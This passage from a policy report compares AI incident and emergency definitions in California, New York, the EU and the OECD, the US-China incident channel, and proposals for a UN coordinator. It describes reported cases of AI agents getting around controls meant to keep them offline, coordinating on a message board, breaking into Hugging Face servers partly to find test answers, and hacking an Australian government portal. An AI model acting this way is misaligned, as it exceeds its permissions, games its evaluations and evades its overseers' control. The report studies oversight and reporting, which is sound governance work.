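- A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to escape its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

The second and fourth kinds depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains another list. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than US$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control.

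Only the fourth kind of incident clearly covers a near miss. If a thief copies a dangerous model's weights but has not yet hurt anyone, the developer has no critical safety incident to report. Gomez and colleagues object that the developer may know about the theft but cannot see what the thief does next, so the report could come only after serious harm.

A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A dangerous capability does not count as an incident by itself, but large developers must regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

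The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. Its definition of a "safety incident" included the theft of weights, a critical failure of controls, unauthorised use, or a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Any of these counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The definition covered many near misses because nobody had to be hurt first.

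The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended law largely adopts California's terms, including its narrower definition of an incident, but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. They will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) argues that the two laws provide for ongoing oversight but not for a crisis. This is fair, because neither law contains a plan for what officials should do after an alarming report. The laws also don't require anyone to inform an international body, whereas a state with a dangerous outbreak must notify WHO.

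### The European Union and the OECD

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm it causes. Under Article 3(49), it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
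- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition of a serious incident covers a fixed list of harms, whatever their cause. A provider does not need to ask whether the model deceived anyone or someone stole its weights. If none of the listed harms has happened, there is no serious incident, even if one was narrowly avoided.

The result concerning fundamental rights is the hardest to apply quickly. Gomez and colleagues point out that officials under time pressure cannot easily test whether someone has breached a legal obligation of this kind, and they suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. National health officials have had a similar problem, disagreeing over when a rise in dengue becomes "serious", but deciding whether a legal obligation has been breached may require a court.

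The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for two groups. One group, providers of high-risk systems such as AI used in hiring or critical infrastructure, must report an incident to the national authority where it occurred. They generally have 15 days, but only ten after a death and two after serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so providers may file few reports before then.

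The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it, ranging from two days for critical infrastructure to 15 for some other harms. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights outside the company's control. Regulators would therefore learn of some events earlier than under California's law, although the code still relies on the act's definition of a serious incident.

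In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published definitions that distinguish actual harm from potential harm. An "AI incident" is an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is one that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". A hazard can be a "circumstance" as well as an event, so the term arguably includes a dangerous capability that a developer finds in testing and has not yet contained.

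The OECD also defines an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that "disrupts the functioning of a community or a society" and may exceed its capacity to cope. This is the closest any of these official texts comes to defining an emergency. The term has no legal consequences, and nobody is responsible for deciding when an event qualifies.

| Definition | Closed list or open criteria | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Does a near miss count? | Does a dangerous capability count? |
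|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: critical safety incident | Closed list of four kinds of event | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some deception by a model | No, but large developers send risk summaries |
| New York: RAISE Act as amended | Largely California's list | Developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Largely as in California | Not by itself |
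| EU AI Act: serious incident, high-risk systems | Open on causes, closed list of harms | Provider to a national authority | 15 days; shorter for deaths and infrastructure | No | No |
| EU code of practice: serious incident, general-purpose models | The act's definition, with a deadline for security breaches | Company to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days | Some security breaches | Not by itself |
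| OECD: AI incident | Open on causes, broad list of harms | No duty to report | None | No | No |
| OECD: AI hazard | Open criteria | No duty to report | None | Yes | Arguably |

The most open definition in the table creates no duty. Most of the definitions that do create duties apply only after someone has been harmed, whereas the Regulations can require a state to report an event before anyone falls ill.

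Waiting for harm is a bigger problem for AI because of what Gomez and colleagues call "detection asymmetry". Developers see most early warning signs but have the least reason to report them, and the authorities that could judge the harm do not see what triggered it. Public databases don't solve this problem. The OECD's monitor, for example, collects news articles over a few days and does not verify them, so it works poorly as an alarm for fast-moving events.

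### The channel between the United States and China

The most concrete arrangement between governments is an incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 summit in California, where President Xi Jinping supported an emergency line for AI. At talks in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. But in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in a channel revived in 2026 after the AI company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments.

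The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" on 25 September. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's State Council used almost the same words the next day but referred to "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither phrase defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had given no starting date and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose.

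Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China channel was meant for either side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

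For now, outside experts can only guess what would trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that it might be enough for an AI agent to gain unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's trigger, one government would warn the other even about a break-in that hurt nobody, while Chan's would probably exclude most break-ins.

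Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The US government cannot warn China about an incident that an American company has not disclosed. A developer that took all 15 days California allows for reporting could leave federal officials uninformed for two weeks, unless the danger was imminent or the news came out another way. WHO also depends on local reporting, as the delay over melamine in Chinese milk showed, but it can question a government about a newspaper story and expect a reply within 24 hours. Neither the United States nor China has announced a comparable duty to answer.

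This channel would include only two countries and would not oblige anyone to warn a third, such as Australia. VOA notes that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account gives a threshold for the incident channel.

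*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. A channel without a precise trigger could still help build that habit. But officials deciding whether to tell a rival about an embarrassing failure would have an easy excuse for silence if the governments had not agreed that such failures trigger the channel.

### Truby's proposal for a UN coordinator

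Jon Truby's essay *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* borrows most directly from the Regulations. Its other models are the treaties on nuclear accidents, emergency telecommunications and cybercrime. Truby, a law scholar at the National University of Singapore, also drew on then-unpublished research on disaster law and earlier global emergencies. The essay appears to have run first in TIME, since his university describes a later one as his second for the magazine.

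Truby defines an AI emergency as "an extraordinary event caused by the development, use, or malfunction of AI" that risks severe harm across borders and is more than any single country can cope with. Governments could act on the mere suspicion that AI was involved, because the first signs might look like an ordinary power cut or security failure.

Like the definition of a PHEIC, Truby's definition requires an extraordinary event and a danger to other countries, and it allows action before the harm has spread. But his also requires the event to be severe and too big for one country to handle, while a PHEIC need only have the potential to require a coordinated response. His capacity test is also ambiguous. If officials read "any single country" literally, the test could exclude a failure that might overwhelm The Gambia but that the United States could handle.

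Under Truby's plan, governments would agree on triggers and a severity scale, and a named global coordinator would quickly bring them together with technical experts, police and disaster specialists. They would exchange reports within minutes, using authenticated analogue methods such as radio if people could no longer trust digital messages. A prepared list of containment measures might include slowing high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control.

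Truby places the coordinator within the UN so that countries without advanced AI would have a voice and get technical help. He does not want a new agency, and he insists that extraordinary powers be lawful, proportionate and open to review. He does not make clear whether the coordinator could order a company to slow its service or only ask its government to do so. He writes that governments already have the legal tools, but WHO can mainly just give advice, and many states have ignored its advice on travel. A coordinator with no more power than WHO's Director-General could not make a government switch off a profitable AI service.

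His later essay, which his university summarises under the title *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, deals with one extreme emergency, in which a system that can outthink any human team escapes human control. He again calls for a UN-backed framework with agreed warning signs and shutdown measures. He also proposes a single authorised channel for communicating with the system, so that companies and governments would not each negotiate with it separately.

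### A flowchart with eight criteria

Truby leaves governments to define the triggers. Gomez and colleagues tried to define them, drawing on California's law, the EU rules and emergency systems in other fields, including the decision instrument in Annex 2 of the Regulations. They began with 27 possible criteria, kept eight and arranged them in a flowchart with three outcomes. "Escalation" means international mobilisation, an "alert" means sharing information or offering support, and the third outcome is no action.

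In the flowchart, an assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident is in scope. Some events then go straight to escalation, such as the theft of weights from a model that would greatly help attackers, expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, or a system evading its developer's control. For other events, the assessor considers how severe the harm is, then whether it could cross borders, and finally whether it might become irreversible. This combination of listed events and general criteria makes the flowchart a hybrid trigger, like Annex 2. The flowchart can also group small incidents that share a cause.

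The researchers tried it on ten reported incidents. They would have escalated five, issued an alert for two and taken no action on three. One of the five was a state-backed group's use of an AI coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. An exposed database with 1.5 million login tokens for AI agents called for an alert because they considered it a near miss. They would have taken no action on an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Truby accepts credible suspicion, so his definition would not exclude the plot for that reason.

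In one of the five escalations, OpenAI had disclosed that roughly 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking in their conversations with ChatGPT. No single moment set the problem off, so it was not an event in the usual sense and would be awkward to call extraordinary under the Regulations. Rising obesity does not qualify for much the same reason.

Ten hand-picked cases cannot show how often the flowchart would lead to escalation, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might judge the cases differently. But five of the ten were escalated, which suggests a much lower bar than that of WHO, which has declared nine PHEICs in nineteen years. "Escalation" may work better as a duty to notify other governments than as a public declaration of emergency. The researchers leave open which institution would run the system, and each government would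 still choose its response under its own laws.

### Other designs

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has a three-level scale with "emergency" in the middle. Gomez and colleagues describe the lowest level, an incident, as contained and recoverable. An emergency is a faster threat that needs immediate national or even international action. A crisis, the highest level, causes large-scale harm, often across borders. On this scale, governments would declare an emergency to prevent the disaster that the OECD's top category describes.

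*Living without an AI kill switch* proposes a narrower system for AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. A group of experts under the G20, the forum of the largest economies, would write basic rules, and an existing international organisation could help run the system. Companies and researchers, as well as governments, could report dangers, so the system would not rely on one official channel. The paper praises the Regulations for letting countries share news of an outbreak "without fear of ostracism or reprisal", but South Africa faced travel bans after it announced Omicron. A company that reports a dangerous model could likewise lose customers or face a ban.

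Some proposals would give emergency powers to national governments. According to TIME, a London think tank wants British officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information, and to restrict public access to AI models during an emergency. Its examples of emergencies include a terrorist attack and the disruption of critical infrastructure. These powers would do far more than declaring a PHEIC does, but they would apply only within the UK.

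China is adapting its existing emergency system for AI. The system has four phases: prevent, warn, respond and recover. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests using methods from companies' own safety policies for the first two. Developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and the result would determine which prepared safeguards applied. A dangerous capability could therefore trigger action before any incident, but only if the tests detected it.

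## Closed list or open criteria for an international AI emergency

Governments have not agreed which AI events they must report to each other. The three drafts below show how a closed list, open criteria and a hybrid trigger might define the events a government must report to an international coordinator. They are this report's own illustrations, and no government has proposed them. The drafts cover reporting because a coordinator cannot declare an emergency without first hearing of the event. As under the Regulations, the declaration would be a separate decision.

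### Three drafts

The closed list requires a government to report that an AI system has:

- given someone substantial help in making or using a weapon that could kill many people;
- escaped its developer's control, so that the developer cannot stop it;
- attacked critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, a hospital or a payment system.

Under a closed list, an event of a kind not listed can't count as an emergency until governments amend the list. AI companies already watch for dangers that such a list might include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, found that company policies set thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and self-replication.

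The open criteria follow the definition of a PHEIC. A government must report anything that may be an extraordinary event, caused or possibly caused by AI, that puts people in other countries at risk and could need a coordinated international response. The harm can be of any kind and, as in the Regulations, it can be only potential. Like Truby's proposed definition, the draft covers suspected causes, but it does not require severe harm.

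The hybrid follows Annex 2. A government must always report the three events on the closed list. For any other event that AI may have caused, officials answer four questions and report the event if the answer to at least two is yes:

- Could the harm be serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread to other countries or happen again there?
- Might other countries respond by blocking the model or the company behind it?

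### Five events put through the drafts

The first event is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with weaker safeguards than it uses for public releases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's servers, partly to find answers to their tests. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

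The second is a breach of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the portal and retrieved some non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

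The other three are types of event. In the first, a developer finds that its model has a critical cyber capability, meaning the model can break into well-defended systems without human help, but nobody has misused it. In the second, fake videos of candidates flood several countries before elections. In the third, companies in many countries replace office workers with AI so quickly that unemployment jumps within a year.

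| Must a government report it? | Closed list | Open criteria | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | No | Probably | Yes |
| Critical cyber capability, no incident | No | Probably | Yes |
| Election deepfakes | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Rapid job losses | No | Possibly | Yes |

The Hugging Face intrusion is hard to place on a closed list, even though such a list should be easy to apply. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not alert staff until 19 July, after which OpenAI began shutting down the tests. Whether the agents had escaped OpenAI's control depends on whether a company can control something it does not know about. No test can confirm that a company has lost control of a model in the way that a laboratory can usually confirm a case of plague.

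The list omits the critical cyber capability, the only event here that governments could learn about before any damage occurs. Drafters could add it as a fourth item if they agreed on a test for it.

The open criteria cover the capability because they require only a potential for harm, as does the OECD's definition of a hazard. The OECD's incident monitor labelled OpenAI's warning about its future models an "AI hazard" in *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025). A machine generated that label, so it is not an official OECD view.

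The Medicare breach is a weaker case by itself. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Together, these incidents look much more like an international problem. Neither the draft nor the definition of a PHEIC specifies when several incidents count as one event.

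The hybrid covers all five events. The Medicare breach was unusual and could happen again elsewhere, so officials would have to report it even though the harm was small. Deepfakes are no longer unusual, but they can do serious harm and cross borders easily. The job losses would be serious and unexpectedly fast.

A coordinator that received reports of these events would probably declare an emergency over few of them, if any. The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest. But by the time OpenAI identified its agents, it was already stopping them, so the main use of a declaration would have been to tell other companies what to check for.

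### The limit that "disease" provides

The hybrid follows Annex 2 closely but covers far more events, because Annex 2 applies only to events involving disease. A jump in unemployment can be serious and unexpected, but no health ministry would report it to WHO. Requiring that an event involve AI does not limit the hybrid in the same way, because people use AI in almost every kind of work.

Drafters could add their own limit, for example by covering only events that could directly injure people or give an AI system unauthorised control of computers or weapons. With that limit, the open criteria and the hybrid would still cover the first three events but would exclude the job losses and, in most cases, the deepfakes.

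The limit would also exclude some real dangers. If a fake recording of a central banker started bank runs in several countries, the coordinator would have to leave the response to others. People could still argue about some cases. A faked order to launch missiles could directly injure people, whereas lies about a candidate might injure people only if they led to riots. Even so, the limit would do more to keep a coordinator out of politics than the choice between a list and open criteria.

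### What a closed list leaves out

Experts' lists of AI dangers have already changed. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale, and evading human control. METR's examples from company policies include automated AI research but not disinformation. Neither set includes agents on separate tasks working together without permission, which was central to the Hugging Face intrusion.

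But the two sets have a lot in common. Weapons and hacking appear in both, and copying itself without human help would be one way for a model to evade control. A short list of the worst dangers may therefore last longer than critics expect. Its main weakness would be that a list of completed disasters covers new ways of causing them only after the damage is done.

Companies may also stay silent about events that are not on a list. OpenAI's agents filled a dormant public wiki with their own posts, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

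OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the wiki incident fits none of the code's categories cleanly, because it caused no measurable harm. Open criteria could catch this kind of warning, because it is unusual for agents to write to each other on someone else's website, and it could happen anywhere.

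OpenAI has since filled part of the gap. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers models that depart from their intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The company decides what to disclose. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, it aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may need to notify an outside party, have no deadline. A framework of this kind would therefore not guarantee that a government hears quickly about a breach of its systems.

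### Where open criteria could lead

Open criteria would give campaigners a reason to bring almost any harm from AI to the coordinator. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists widespread disinformation and mass unemployment alongside engineered pandemics. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD official argues that AI's effects on society, the economy and jobs "can be just as serious as losing control over AI agents". These problems may well be serious, but a body staffed to investigate a runaway model would know little about labour markets, and declaring an emergency is a poor way to change them.

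Speech would be harder to keep out, because governments already want action on it. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, China's representative called on technology companies to counter misinformation and hate speech, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. If a coordinator could declare an emergency over deepfakes, a government might cite the declaration to remove genuine videos too. Switzerland made a reservation over a few undefined words about misinformation in the Regulations, and an AI regime that openly covered election content would meet far more resistance.

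Ordinary business decisions could also qualify. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) has another machine-generated hazard label, for a company's decision to close a safety team. That decision may have been bad and arguably makes future harm more likely. But a government could not report every such decision, and the coordinator would struggle to find the urgent cases.

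WHO has declared only nine PHEICs, none of them over climate change. Defenders of open criteria can argue that this record suggests a broad duty to report need not produce many declarations. The comparison is weaker for AI, because without a limit like the IHR's restriction to disease, the coordinator would have to refuse requests for declarations on judgement alone, and each refusal would look political.

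One advantage of a closed list is that companies and officials would know in advance what they had to report. Under open criteria, a company could say it thought an intrusion was ordinary, but it could hardly say that about an attack on a power grid if such attacks were on a list. The hybrid keeps this certainty for the worst events, and with a subject limit the hybrid would not cover speech or jobs.

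### Objections to international control

The United States objects to international control under any of these designs. At the Security Council on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he argued elected legislatures should make the rules for their own people. He accepted international dialogue but did not want it to turn into governance.

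This objection is strongest against a body that could give orders, since voters could not remove its head, and weaker against a duty to report, which would leave each government free to choose its response. The United States has already agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. But a clause denying the coordinator any power over national measures would probably not satisfy the American government, just as similar assurances about WHO did not.

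China's position is more open. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says the country is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. At the Security Council, it complained that "certain major Powers" wanted to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. China would presumably resist a regime that let its rivals decide which models were too dangerous to share.

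On 21 September, 22 leaders, including those of Finland, Norway, Germany, Canada and Australia, went further in a statement calling on UN members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. A trigger based only on capability would cover the third event in the table, but it would miss the two OpenAI incidents unless the models involved had already crossed a threshold.

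Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, named three concerns: biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and lethal autonomous systems. These could start a closed list. He would personally prefer a UN body like the IAEA, but InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that he left the form open because some governments have doubts about the UN.

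Even scholars who favour international control have raised practical objections. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the law scholar Jianyun Huang argues for a world AI organisation with binding standards and enforcement, building on a Chinese proposal of July 2025. But he concedes that the IAEA's statute took many years to conclude and that its members often deadlock. He suggests starting with a general treaty and adding duties in later protocols. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. SARS helped the 2005 revision in this way, but negotiators already had a draft by then. Without a draft, governments would probably write a list based on the disaster that had just happened.

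### How AI events differ from outbreaks

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Disease is a useful example, but people outside the responsible organisation can see an outbreak. Patients go to hospitals, where doctors notice them, and a journalist can count the ambulances. The best evidence of what an AI agent did, however, is in its developer's records.

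In the Medicare case, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not emailed the agency. OpenAI sent that email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had since learned to share partial information. The Regulations address the same temptation to wait by requiring states to report an event that *may* be an emergency.

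Outsiders can still find some evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and Reuters exposed the wiki. A coordinator could use such reports as WHO uses news stories, and ask the developer's government for a reply within 24 hours. But the government would have to ask the company, and no outside body could easily check the answer. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its failures.

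Secret government programmes are a harder problem, because a military laboratory would have strong reasons to hide a failure. Huang leaves military AI to separate treaties. Under the Regulations, a state must report an outbreak even if the germ came from a weapons laboratory. An AI regime could likewise require a country to report that an agent had entered its computers, even if nobody knew who had built the agent. This rule would still miss a failure that stayed inside the laboratory.

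AI events can also move too fast for the Regulations' deadlines. The agents went from finding leaked Hugging Face credentials to controlling several groups of the company's servers in about two days. A government that took the full 72 hours allowed for assessing and reporting an outbreak would have notified the coordinator after the worst was over.

Shorter deadlines would not fix the larger delays, which came before any deadline began to run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the staff who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. Even a one-hour reporting deadline would not have helped until someone connected the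 two.

Governments can be slow too. OpenAI sent its Medicare warning to an address for tips from the public, where staff read it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach after nine days. Truby wants every country to name a 24-hour contact point for AI emergencies, similar to the National IHR Focal Points. This would cost little and would help under any of the three drafts.

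The third difference is that nobody has agreed how to measure the harm from an AI incident, whereas health officials can at least count patients and deaths. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australian officials rated the Medicare breach as low in impact, while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Both judgements were reasonable, because the agent took little of value but ignored the barriers meant to stop it. Officials could instead measure how many systems an agent entered, how much control it gained and how long it went unnoticed. These figures would describe an intrusion fairly well, but they would not help officials compare it with a weapons plot.

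### WHO's restraints and binding orders

Several rules limit what WHO's Director-General can do, and an AI regime could copy only some of them easily.

| Restraint on WHO | In an AI regime |
|---|---|
| The subject is the international spread of disease | Drafters would have to write a limit, because "AI" does not provide one |
| The Director-General consults the affected state | Possible, but the developer, the servers and the victims may be in three countries |
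| Outside experts advise on a declaration | Possible, though many experts work for AI companies or depend on them for access |
| Recommendations are not binding | A choice for the drafters |
| States can reject amendments | Possible, but a regime without the United States or China would miss most leading developers |
| Measures must respect human rights and match the risk | Possible, and more important if a measure could affect speech |

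If the coordinator could only give advice, a false alarm would waste some time, cause some embarrassment and possibly lose the company involved some customers. Missing a real danger would be worse, which favours broad criteria. Governments could still ignore the advice, as many have ignored WHO's advice on travel.

Some people want an AI body to do more than advise. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Such a slowdown could come from an agreement between governments or an order from the organisation itself.

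The case for a closed list would be stronger if orders were binding. An order to switch off a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it, so a mistaken order could do serious harm. Under open criteria, one official could shut down a service in dozens of countries by judging a situation "extraordinary". Companies and governments would also need to know beforehand what could lead to such an order.

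However, the event that most needs a quick order may be one that the drafters of a closed list did not foresee. They could partly address this by limiting what the coordinator can order instead of which events qualify. For example, the coordinator might be able to pause a model for 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless governments voted to extend it. An independent panel could review the order in the meantime. This would be safer than an open-ended power, but a three-day pause could still do a lot of damage if a critical service depended on the model.

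A sensible system would use open criteria, limited by subject, for reports and advice, and a short closed list for binding orders. Enforcement would remain the main difficulty. Unless the United States and China agreed in advance to obey a new coordinator, its orders would mostly bind countries that have no leading AI developers.
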